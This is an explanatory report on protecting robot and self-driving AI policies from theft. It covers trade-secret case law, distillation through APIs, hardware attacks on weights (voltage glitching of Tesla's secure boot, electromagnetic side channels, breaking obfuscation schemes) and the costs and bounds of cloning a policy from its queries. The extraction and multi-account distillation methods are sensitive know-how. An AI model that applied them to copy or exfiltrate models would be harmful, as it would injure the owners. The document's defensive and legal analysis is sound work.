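Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. A court order kept Li from starting work there until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. Since Li never worked at OpenAI, xAI had little basis for arguing that OpenAI had used what he took. The order may still have protected xAI better than damages awarded later would have.

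California law made the case harder. Some other states let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California courts reject this argument because it would restrict employees' freedom to change jobs. A robotics company suing a competitor in California needs facts about the competitor's own conduct, even if it can prove that an engineer left with the weights.

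Owners have sometimes succeeded with indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case, the self-driving company WeRide alleged that its former chief executive and its former head of hardware had taken source code to a start-up called AllRide. AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left WeRide. WeRide's expert believed AllRide could not have developed the technology independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs elsewhere. The expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, and in 2020 imposed the most severe penalty available on the defendants for destroying evidence.

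CreateAI made a similar argument about speed, but Bot Auto had been operating for more than a year by the time of the lawsuit and could cite new tools that made development faster. Such arguments will probably weaken as these tools improve. Open models also weaken them, because a start-up can download a capable policy and demonstrate it within weeks without stealing anything.

Shared mistakes can be more persuasive evidence of copying. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a 2015 case about design software, a judge let the claims proceed after Autodesk alleged that a competitor's products contained the same peculiar bugs as its own. Two robot policies might also share an odd failure, but the owner would have to show that it didn't come from a public model on which both were built.

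### Distillation and reverse engineering

A competitor that distils a policy through an API does not obtain the owner's files. Companies have reported large distillation campaigns against language models. Whether trade-secret law forbids distillation depends on whether the competitor has acquired a secret and whether it used improper means to do so.

Copying a policy by querying it is arguably reverse engineering, since the owner sells access to the policy and the customer studies how it behaves. Sokhansanj adds that the owner can hardly call ordinary outputs secret when it sends them to anyone with an account. Beck Reed Riden sets out the opposing argument that the outputs matter only as a way to reconstruct what the network has learned. On this view, the owner deliberately withheld the weights, and the competitor is trying to obtain their value through thousands or millions of queries.

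In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was public, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many by machine could count as improper means, because no person could practicably have collected them by hand. The owner of a robot policy could make the same argument about a program that sends the policy millions of artificial camera images.

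The comparison is imperfect because the defendants in *Compulife* had copied much of an existing database, whereas distillation trains a new network to imitate the original policy. A robot also has to query its policy automatically many times a minute, so automation alone would not distinguish a copier from an honest customer. Fake accounts or queries unrelated to any real robot would be better evidence of improper conduct. Sokhansanj considers a trade-secret claim against distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law, but thinks that could change if a copier obtained internal information that the owner does not normally release.

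In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway, another medical AI company, for using prompts to extract information from OpenEvidence's system. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) presented the case as a test of whether such extraction was legal reverse engineering. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims, according to the law firm Steptoe, so the court did not resolve the question. Its breach-of-contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. In 2026, Beck Reed Riden found no published decision directly about distillation.

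An insider can make distillation easier and give the owner a stronger claim. For example, an engineer who knows which traffic scenes reveal most about a driving policy could use that knowledge to plan a competitor's queries. The law firm Beck Reed Riden suggests that such a method could be a trade secret, even if each query is lawful.

### What terms of service add

A company can make customers agree not to train competing models on its outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic have such terms for their language models, and a robotics company could put similar ones in its API contract. The company can then sue for breach of contract without proving that a robot's actions or a model's weights are trade secrets. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law the main battleground, partly because copyright does not protect a system's methods or functions.

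The owner still has to prove what the customer did with the outputs. A customer might say it recorded the actions only to check its own policy against them. Testing and distillation can both involve many organised queries, so the API logs may not show which one the customer was doing.

The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law lists as an open question whether breaking such terms also turns reverse engineering into trade-secret theft. The answer matters because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who films robotaxis from a pavement has not agreed to the operator's terms, and a company that receives a distilled policy may not have either. Trade-secret law can apply to a recipient who knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly, but this helps the owner only if the distillation was improper.

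Breaking terms of service does not usually violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Act covers access to parts of a computer system that are off limits to the user, not the use of permitted access for improper purposes. Sokhansanj thinks someone copying an AI policy may violate the Act by returning under false identities after the provider has cut them off. Owners therefore have good reason to close suspicious accounts promptly and record the closures.

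The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, but it had not become law as of July. Sokhansanj describes the bill's proposed sanctions as better suited to punishing foreign copiers than to stopping distillation.

A customer who takes apart a lawfully purchased robot and reads its weights could argue that this is reverse engineering. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* explains that the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. A manufacturer can therefore strengthen its position by leasing its robots, or by selling them under terms that forbid extraction. A robotaxi operator has less need of such terms because it keeps ownership of its cars, and someone who steals one to read its computer cannot claim to have acquired it lawfully.

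## Extracting a policy from a vehicle or robot, and hardware protection

Someone who buys a robot with a policy on board can open the machine, attach measuring equipment and keep trying to read the weights for months without the manufacturer knowing. A thief may not need a complete vehicle. Three doctoral students in Berlin who studied Tesla's driving computer bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. If every machine of one type runs the same network, a thief who extracts it from one machine has the network used in all of them.

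Manufacturers therefore encrypt the weights and isolate them from the rest of the machine. Few published tests of these protections seem to use driving or robot policies. Most of the recent research uses language models, or small image-recognition networks running on NVIDIA boards.

### From storage to the chip

The weights are normally stored in a file in flash storage, which keeps its contents when the power is off. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and other machines, can encrypt the whole disk. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* describes a trusted application that generates the passphrase during start-up, and its *Disk Encryption Concepts* explains that each device has its own passphrase. Someone who moves the storage to another computer therefore gets only encrypted data.

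Once the board has unlocked the disk, the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. The manufacturer therefore has to control which software runs, usually through secure boot. The processor first runs code built into the chip, which checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If a user installs a different operating system to read the weights, the signature check should fail and the computer should not start it. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, part of an older guide to its vehicle software, lists secure boot and disk encryption among the platform's protections.

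The computer then loads the weights into main memory. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, Jetson Orin boards have been able to encrypt all of this memory since a software release in January 2023. The feature is on by default on Orin and the newer Jetson Thor, and adds little delay. It protects against someone who attaches probes to the memory's wiring. But the chip decrypts the data automatically whenever software reads it, so a program with full control of the operating system can still read the weights.

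The processor or accelerator has to work with unencrypted weights because it multiplies them by the input. On a typical board, this exposes the weights to privileged software once the disk is unlocked, and to physical measurement while the chip is calculating.

### Bypassing secure boot in a Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot computer has secure boot and encrypted storage. In December 2023 researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed that they could bypass these protections by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage, which made a security check go wrong. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the programme entry for their talk, reports that they gained full control of the system. They could extract its code, user data and a key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. Notebookcheck put the cost of their tools at 600 euros.

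The group then tested Hardware 4, the computer version Tesla introduced in 2023. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report 292 successes in 60,083 attempts over half an hour. At about 33 attempts per second, that is about one success every six seconds, not counting the time to prepare the board. They measured this on only one chip. They had to remove more components than on the previous version, but found no new protection against the attack.

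Tesla also encrypts the weights separately. Its servers send each car a weight encryption key that only that car's computer can decrypt. The computer decrypts the weights inside the protected memory of its neural-network accelerator, and the decrypted weights never leave this memory. But one of the board's processors holds the key unencrypted in its own memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key among the secrets that an attacker can extract.

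Someone with this key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the weights on another computer. The researchers do not report doing this, and the chip's root key seems to be safe. They recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware slots, where the encryption hardware can use them but software cannot read them.

Tesla cannot easily fix this kind of weakness with an update, because an update does not change the chip. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reports that the researchers took a similar view of a hardware attack on Tesla's infotainment computer. A voltage fault also defeated the boot protection of an NVIDIA chip found in an Autopilot computer and a Mercedes-Benz infotainment system, and exposed decryption keys for later stages of start-up.

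Newer robot computers can store keys on a separate security chip. According to the trade publication Industry EMEA, Infineon supplies one for Jetson Thor that securely stores the keys to AI models and lets an operator check remotely which software a machine has started. This should make it harder to steal a key from storage, but the main processor still has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

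Stronger protection also has a downside for the public. The Berlin researchers argue that Tesla's security prevents outsiders from accessing camera recordings and sensor data that could help them investigate crashes.

### Keys that belong to one machine

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) extracted the complete file system of a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. The robot's configuration files had two layers of encryption. One layer used the same key on every G1, which Mayoral-Vilches found in less than 0.02 seconds. The other used a key derived from the individual robot's hardware identifiers, and Mayoral-Vilches could not fully break that layer.

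The study covers configuration files, not policy weights, but a company that encrypts weights faces the same choice. With a shared key, a thief who has taken one robot apart can decrypt files from all the others, including any later updates that use the same key. Keys tied to individual machines prevent this.

They protect weights less than they protect personal data, though, because a thief who wants the policy can attack any robot that runs it, including one they have bought, while stealing a customer's recordings requires attacking that customer's robot.

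The G1 had no separate hardware security module, but Mayoral-Vilches considers its security probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. This suggests that policies are easier to copy from many other robots.

### Recovering weights from electromagnetic signals

A processor emits faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it is handling. An attacker who knows the network's inputs can predict the signal for each possible value of a weight, then find the value whose prediction best matches the measured signal. This is a side-channel attack, which uses physical traces of a calculation. It can work even if the software has no flaws.

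*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two Jetson boards running versions of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network. It assumed the attacker could open the device and already knew the network's design.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
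| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

On one computer, the method is far too slow to copy a large policy. At six minutes per weight, a network with one billion weights would take about 11,400 years. The calculations can run in parallel, but finishing within about a year would still take more than 10,000 such computers. Deeper layers can also be harder to extract. On the Orin Nano, their signals depended on four 8-bit weights at once, which raised the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues could not afford to extract their whole test network, although they thought a well-funded company or state could.

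The attack has since become more efficient. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on an Orin Nano. They targeted calculations on its Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that large networks usually use. By combining three signals that depended on the same weight, they identified one weight after about 10,000 measurements. They say BarraCUDA requires millions.

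*Kraken* also points out a possible shortcut. Developers often fine-tune a public model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief who recognises the public model needs to extract only the added weights. At BarraCUDA's speed of six minutes per weight, 1,000 computers could do the calculations for five million added weights in about three weeks.

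That estimate is probably optimistic for a thief, since both studies recovered weights from small convolutional networks. Language model weights are harder to recover because an attacker cannot freely choose the numbers that enter the first layer. A VLA also takes camera images, which an attacker can vary, so its image-processing layers may be easier to attack than the rest.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues also detected signals related to individual weights of a language model from one metre away, through glass. They used a desktop graphics card and assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights. They do not consider this kind of remote attack practical yet.

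Memory encryption does not prevent these attacks, because the signals come from calculations inside the processor, after decryption. Metal shielding can block signals at a distance, but a buyer can remove it. A manufacturer can also randomize the order of the multiplications or mix random numbers into them, though BarraCUDA warns that such measures may slow a real-time system too much. NVIDIA acknowledged the paper's findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a robot maker cannot do if its customers own the robots.

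### Trusted execution and split networks

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate selected programs and data, even from the operating system. Arm TrustZone, a common TEE, divides a processor into an ordinary area and a protected one. If the whole policy ran in the protected area, an attacker who took over the ordinary operating system still could not read the policy's weights.

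Large policies often do not fit in protected memory. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum gives the default size of Jetson Thor's protected memory as 80 megabytes, in the thread *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?* NVIDIA lists 128 gigabytes of memory for the whole board. A policy with three billion weights needs at least 3 gigabytes, even at one byte per weight.

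Some systems run the whole model under protection. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs a language model in TrustZone on a mobile device and lets the protected area use the device's neural-network accelerator. Decrypting the model makes it slower to load. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI on mobile devices, describes a similar system called FlexServe, which can switch memory and the accelerator between protected and ordinary use. A robot maker could do the same if its chips allow it.

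Most methods split the network instead, according to *Amulet* (2025). One of them, DarkneTZ, puts only some layers in the TEE and leaves the rest readable. Other methods disguise the weights, send them to an ordinary accelerator for the heavy calculations, and correct the result inside the TEE. For example, the TEE can add a mask to the private weights W:

W′ = W + ABᵀ

A and B are secret matrices with only a few columns, and Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. The accelerator receives W′ and multiplies the input X by it. The TEE then subtracts (XA)Bᵀ, which leaves the correct answer, XW. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and A and B have 16 columns each, this correction takes less than 1% of the multiplications needed to compute XW. A completely random mask would hide the weights better, but removing it would take as much work in the TEE as multiplying by W.

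Other schemes reorder the columns of W or multiply each by a secret number. Suppose the TEE doubles a column from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The column still points in the same direction. If W was fine-tuned from a public model whose corresponding column is (3.1, 3.9), an attacker can match the two columns by their similar directions and begin to undo the reordering and scaling.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used this kind of similarity to break several published schemes, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. Their attack compares repeated observations of the disguised weights with the public model. It then fine-tunes the partly recovered network on the original's answers, typically using less than 1% as much data as the original training. This produces a substitute that performs similarly but isn't an exact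 copy. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another successful attack on ArrowCloak.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the substitute's accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve without seeing the weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the new disguise might do better. Their largest test model had 1.5 billion parameters. The attack requires a private policy that comes from a public model, and many do, so a robot maker should not rely on these disguises alone.

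### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing extends the protected environment to the accelerator and encrypts the connection to it, so the owner does not need to disguise the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips. Well-configured language models lost about 1–3% of their throughput, compared with 30–40% for some poorly configured ones. NVIDIA's earlier H100 did not encrypt its own memory, but the next generation does, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

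Robots cannot yet benefit much from this. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* indicates that the feature works only on separate graphics processors, not on Thor. A company could use it on a server at a customer's site, but the customer would still have physical access to the machine.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets through a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit memory encryption that always produces the same result for the same data at the same address. Preventing this requires changes to the processor, and *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust fix.

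Jetson's memory encryption uses AES-XTS, one of the methods that *TEE Anchor* identifies as having this weakness. Neither attack targeted a Jetson board, and such a device would be harder to insert if the memory were soldered to the board. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that it is hard for outsiders to judge how secure NVIDIA's system is because so much of its design is secret.

### Delay and the server alternative

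A protection that slows the policy can make a vehicle or robot react too late. The driving model Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to compute a path. If a car needed a new path every 100 milliseconds, a 3% slowdown would make each path about 2 milliseconds late, and a 40% slowdown would make it about 39 milliseconds late. These figures are only a rough guide because Asad and Grunseid measured throughput on language models.

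Keeping the policy on a server removes the weights from the machine but adds a network delay. Suppose a robot arm carries out 50 actions per second and requests a new chunk of actions after every ten, or every 200 milliseconds. If the policy takes 99 milliseconds to run, 101 milliseconds remain for sending the images to the server and the actions back. With a slower connection, the robot would have to carry out more of each chunk before receiving a correction.

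A robot arm folding laundry can usually pause if its connection fails. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 7.5 metres during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, and a tunnel could cut off its connection for much longer. The car could follow its last path for a few seconds, but it could not respond to anything new. It therefore needs at least a fallback policy on board, even if the company keeps a better one on a server.

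## Copying a policy from its outputs

Keeping a policy on a server protects its weights, but the server still has to send out actions. Anyone who records those actions and the observations that led to them has training data for behaviour cloning. They must still pay to train a new network, but they don't have to break any encryption.

### Extraction as imitation learning

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs. Some attackers can query the model with data similar to its training data, while those without such data must invent queries and use the answers to improve the next round. Someone copying a robot policy can usually start with realistic images, because researchers have published many robot recordings.

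Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, proved that extracting a policy is a form of imitation learning, in which a student learns from a teacher's behaviour. They define an extraction as successful if the copy earns nearly the same total reward as the original and chooses its actions with nearly the same probabilities. They showed that an imitation method achieves both if it keeps the student's actions close to the teacher's and the few actions that differ have little effect on the reward. The proof assumes that the copier searches among policies of the same kind as the teacher.

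A company that copies a policy to get a working robot only needs the copy to perform about as well as the original. Someone looking for ways to make the original fail has more use for a copy that closely matches its behaviour, including its mistakes.

### What a copier can record

The quality of the training data depends on the copier's access to the policy.

| Access | Observations | Actions | Choice of situations |
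|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Views from the copier's own cameras | Estimates from visible movement | Very little |
| Recording on a machine the copier owns | The machine's own sensor readings | Exact commands | Real scenes that the copier can arrange |
| Querying an API | Any images and readings the copier sends | Exact commands | Almost any, including artificial scenes |

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes three problems for an observer who has only video. The camera's clock doesn't match the policy's, friction and inertia change the commands before they become movement, and the measurements are noisy. Someone trying to copy the policy also needs to know its inputs. A person following a robotaxi can record its path, which is roughly what a driving policy such as Alpamayo 2 Super outputs, but sees the traffic from a different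 position. Video of a robot arm may not show the force of its grip at all.

The owner of a robot can avoid these problems by recording its camera images and motor commands directly. But a good policy rarely gets into difficult situations, so most of the recordings will show routine ones. The owner can add some variety by nudging the arm or moving an object during a grasp, then recording how the policy recovers.

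An API customer can also send an image of a gripper that has already missed the cup, without waiting for the policy to miss it. This helps because the copy makes mistakes that the original doesn't.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a run consists of T decisions, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the situations that the teacher encounters. Each decision can cost at most 1, for example because the robot makes no progress. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an upper limit on how much worse than its teacher the student can do:

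extra cost ≤ εT²

Until its first mistake, the student stays in situations that the teacher could also have reached. After that, it may reach situations missing from the recordings, so the bound counts every later step as a mistake. A first mistake at step t leads to at most T − t + 1 mistakes, including itself, which is never more than T. The chance of a first mistake at step t is at most the error rate at that step, and the error rates for all the steps add up to εT. Multiplying this sum by T, the maximum number of mistakes, gives the bound of εT².

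With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the limit is 0.001 × 500² = 250 steps, or half the run. At five decisions per second, the run would last 100 seconds. The student reaches this limit only if all its mistakes fall on the first step, which gives it a 50% chance of failing immediately. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the student never recovers, it makes at least one mistake in 39% of runs and loses an average of about 107 steps per run.

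Ross and colleagues' alternative is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student first learns from recordings of the teacher. It then controls the robot, and the copier queries the teacher for the action it would take in each situation the student reaches. The copier adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the student and repeats the process. If a student tends to drift towards the kerb, the dataset soon contains images taken near the kerb, paired with the teacher's commands to steer back towards the lane.

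The bound is then

extra cost ≤ uεT

plus a small constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the student reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To see where this comes from, imagine a run that the teacher controls from start to finish. Now let the student take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all 500. Each change gives the student one more step. It makes a difference only if the student disagrees with the teacher there, and then costs at most u. Adding up the T changes gives uεT.

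| Method | Assumption | Extra cost for ε = 0.001, T = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Worst case, with all errors on the first step | 250 |
| Plain cloning | Errors equally likely at each step, no recovery | About 107 |
| Asking the teacher about the student's situations | One mistake costs at most 5 steps | 2.5 |
| Asking the teacher about the student's situations | One mistake costs at most 1 step | 0.5 |

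The comparison uses the same ε for both methods, which favours DAgger, since its student has to learn the right action in a wider range of situations. DAgger's advantage also depends on u. If a robot drops a towel, it can pick it up again, so u is small, but if it drops a glass, the rest of the run may fail. When u is as large as T, the two bounds are the same. DAgger's guarantee can also require many rounds of training, and the number grows at least in proportion to uT.

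This method works through a hosted API because the teacher policy can output commands without controlling the robot. It also works with a sealed package on the customer's premises if the customer can intercept its commands. In that case, the student controls the robot while the teacher receives the same images, and the customer records the teacher's commands without sending them to the motors.

### Where the bounds can mislead

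The bounds describe the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the copy's total score cannot fall short of the teacher's by more than the length of the run, and proves that, in the worst case, a method that can keep asking the teacher does no better than cloning.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that plain cloning can also produce a gap between student and teacher that grows only in proportion to T. A longer recording contains more examples, which can reduce ε enough to cancel one of the two factors of T. For deterministic teachers, the result requires one network that makes all the decisions and can represent the teacher exactly. The training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student according to how low a probability it gave the teacher's action. In tests on a simulated walking robot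 and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with the length of the run after adjustment for the larger total reward.

For robots, cloning can be worse than εT². The original bound counts each decision as right or wrong, so a steering angle of 2.01 degrees counts as wrong if the original policy chose 2.00. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a student whose action depends smoothly on its observation, with no randomness, can have errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the machine naturally settles down after a disturbance. An error that grew by 1% at every step, for example, would be 145 times as large after 500 steps.

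Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around this. In their simulations, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than an ordinary network, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced it further. They also proved that plain cloning can work well if the teacher's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and more varied data as remedies.

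Modern robot policies already output actions in chunks and often use diffusion or flow matching, so a copier who follows normal practice gets some of this protection without extra effort. A copier who owns the robot can also collect more varied data by disturbing it during a task. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the machine itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. A humanoid that falls over without constant correction might be such a machine, and being able to query the teacher could matter most there.

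### Early experiments on simple games

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied policies for CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. They trained three target policies with different reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO2, and recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of each. A student policy learned first from these recordings and then by practising in its own copy of the environment. The practice required access to the same simulator and the rewards the target received.

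They copied the policies in order to sabotage them. They used each copy to train an attacker that decided when to falsify the original policy's observations. The attackers falsified only about 6 to 11 observations per run, on average, and lowered the original policies' scores by 478 to 491 points out of a possible 500.

The amount of data mattered much more in another test. Behzadan and Hsu looked for tiny changes to an observation that would make the copy choose a different action, then checked whether the same changes also fooled the original. With 5,000 recorded observations of the DQN policy, this worked about 175 times in a 500-step run, compared with three times with 1,000 observations. The copies had not trained long enough to become optimal players, so the study shows that an imperfect copy can help an attacker, but not that it could replace the original.

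Chen and colleagues tested how closely a copy could match the target policy. They assumed that the copier could run the target in its normal environment and record its observations and actions, but knew nothing about its network or training. They first tried to identify the training algorithm from the policy's behaviour. They trained 250 policies with five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, and trained a classifier on them. On CartPole, the classifier identified the algorithm correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

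They then trained the copy with generative adversarial imitation learning. One network learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's, while the copy learns to make this harder. In one example, the copy earned less reward than the original in the first round of training and matched it in the second. When the original had been trained with PPO, the two policies assigned very similar probabilities to each action in 97% of situations. A separately trained PPO policy behaved quite differently from the original, so the similarity did not come merely from learning the same task.

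Chen and colleagues found that copies rarely performed well if the copier chose the wrong algorithm. This may be a limit of their method, because later work has copied large policies into networks of a very different design. CartPole was the only task on which they measured how closely the copies matched the originals. In CartPole, the policy chooses between two actions, and a simulator can produce unlimited data. They also copied policies for the video game Pong, but used those copies to find altered inputs that would fool the originals. They expected the method to work for robot navigation and movement but didn't test it on either.

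### Copying a large robot policy

Developers now routinely distil VLAs to make them faster, and their results suggest what a well-equipped copier could achieve. In *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation*, Shi, Zhang and Lu (2026) used their method, VLA-AD, to train student models with 158 million parameters from two teacher models, OpenVLA (7 billion) and π0.5 (which they list at 4 billion).

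Each teacher performed LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the student learned to reproduce the movements and gripper commands from the teacher's successful runs only. A separate vision-language model described what the robot was doing, such as approaching or grasping an object, and the student used these descriptions only during training. The table gives average success over three groups of ten tasks, with 600 trials per policy.

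| Teacher | Teacher's success | Student trained without descriptions | Student trained with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.0% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.5% | 92.8% | 94.5% |

The student of π0.5 did better than its teacher, possibly because Shi and colleagues had removed the teacher's failures from the data. Even without the descriptions, it did about as well as the teacher. The OpenVLA result with descriptions is slightly inflated, because the researchers trained students with four settings and reported the best one for each group of tasks. They reused those settings for π0.5, so that comparison is less biased.

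Copying took little money or computing time. Describing the 81,000 camera frames for each group of tasks cost about $7, and training a student took about 22 hours on one graphics processor. At OpenVLA's measured speed, producing actions for 81,000 frames would take just under six hours, excluding failed runs.

Copying a policy may be harder for a thief than it was for Shi and colleagues, who had a simulator with the right tasks that could instantly reset a scene and determine whether the robot had succeeded. A thief working with a real robot would have to arrange the objects, reset them after each attempt and discard the failures. Shi and colleagues also tested the student only on tasks for which it had seen the teacher's actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it acquired any of the teacher's ability on other tasks, which is the expensive part of a general policy to develop.

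### What the interface gives away

An API that returns only finished actions gives the copier less information than one that also shows how the policy produced them. Ning and colleagues worked with a hidden base policy that returned its predicted velocity at each step of generation. They trained a small network, with about 1% as many parameters as the base policy, to predict the same velocities. The base policy took ten steps to generate each action chunk, so every chunk supplied ten training targets.

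The small network's predictions pointed in nearly the same direction as the base policy's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means an identical direction. Ning and colleagues then trained a second version on human demonstrations and used the difference between the two to steer the base policy towards a new task. The steered policy succeeded in 64% of simulated trials, compared with 50% when they trained the first network on finished actions instead.

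Velocities reveal so much because of how flow matching works. Generation starts from pure noise, z, which contains no information about which action the policy will choose. A perfectly trained network's first velocity is therefore the average of all its possible action chunks for that observation, minus z. A customer who receives both the velocity and z can add them to get this average from a single query. With only finished actions, the customer would need about 100 queries about the same observation to estimate the average to within a tenth of the actions' normal spread. Velocities at later steps show how the policy separates its options, such as pulling out around a parked van or waiting behind it.

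Ning and colleagues built small networks that handled one task at a time and still needed the base policy. They did not try to build a copy that works alone. The fall from 64% to 50% therefore measures how useful the velocities were for steering, and a test of full extraction might show a larger or smaller difference.

A policy's text output can also help someone copy it. Alpamayo 2 Super can explain its manoeuvres, and a copier could use those explanations the way VLA-AD used descriptions, which raised the OpenVLA student's success rate by 7 percentage points.

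### Is it worth copying a general policy?

Amir and colleagues argue that distillation might remove their watermark but may not be feasible or worthwhile for a large policy. Such a policy is trained on many robots and tasks, while the copier may have only a few robots, or access through an API with usage charges and rate limits. They add that distillation often reduces performance. They did not test these arguments experimentally.

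The rough estimates in the table show where the argument is strongest. They assume ten robots working 20 hours a day, each requesting a new action chunk five times a second, or 18,000 queries an hour per robot. The amount of data needed to copy a general policy is uncertain, so the longer durations correspond to possible training set sizes.

| Amount of data | Robot hours | Queries | Time with ten robots |
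|---|---|---|---|
| One group of ten tasks in VLA-AD | 4.5 | 81,000 | 27 minutes |
| A moderate robot dataset | 1,000 | 18 million | 5 days |
| A large robot dataset | 10,000 | 180 million | 50 days |
| As many hours as GEN-1's pretraining | 500,000 | 9 billion | Almost 7 years |

Resetting the scene would add to these times. In the earlier teleoperation example, 20 seconds of usable data took 50 seconds to collect. At that rate, ten robots would need 125 days instead of 50 to collect the large dataset, but a single robot would need almost three and a half years.

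An API customer can send images and joint readings from old recordings and store the answers, without running a robot for every query. With 100 accounts, each making five queries a second, 180 million queries would take about four days. Teleoperation labour and processing cost about $247 per usable hour in the earlier estimate. One account makes 18,000 queries an hour, so querying would be cheaper than teleoperation if each query cost less than about 1.4 cents. This assumes that the copier already has suitable recordings and that an hour of the policy's answers is worth as much as an hour of human demonstrations.

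The policy may give poor outputs for recordings from a robot unfamiliar to it. Physical Intelligence's service has customers first fine-tune a model on data from their own robots. A customer who copied such a model would mainly get its behaviour on their own robot and tasks, and would learn less about what the original could do on other robots and tasks.

Driving policies are also difficult to copy because their responses to rare events appear in the data only if those events happen. Ten cars averaging 30 miles an hour for ten hours a day would cover 1.1 million miles in a year, while Waymo's fleet covers about 50 million every quarter. A copier doesn't need to repeat all the driving that trained the policy, but the recordings might never include a child running into the road. An API that accepted artificial camera images would let the copier create such scenes.

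Amir and colleagues are therefore probably right about someone who wants all the abilities of a general policy and has only a few robots. Their argument is less persuasive for a narrow product. A firm that wants a robot to pack one kind of box could copy that skill with a modest number of queries, and VLA-AD shows that the copy need not perform worse. But narrow skills are also the cheapest to teach with a firm's own recordings. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each new task, so copying one skill may save only a few hundred dollars in labour.

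The best target for a copier may lie between these two cases. Like an honest competitor, a copier can start from a public model such as π0.5, and then needs to learn only what the private policy does better. If the private policy is good at a few hundred valuable warehouse tasks, copying that skill could save years of data collection without requiring billions of queries.

### The campaigns against Claude

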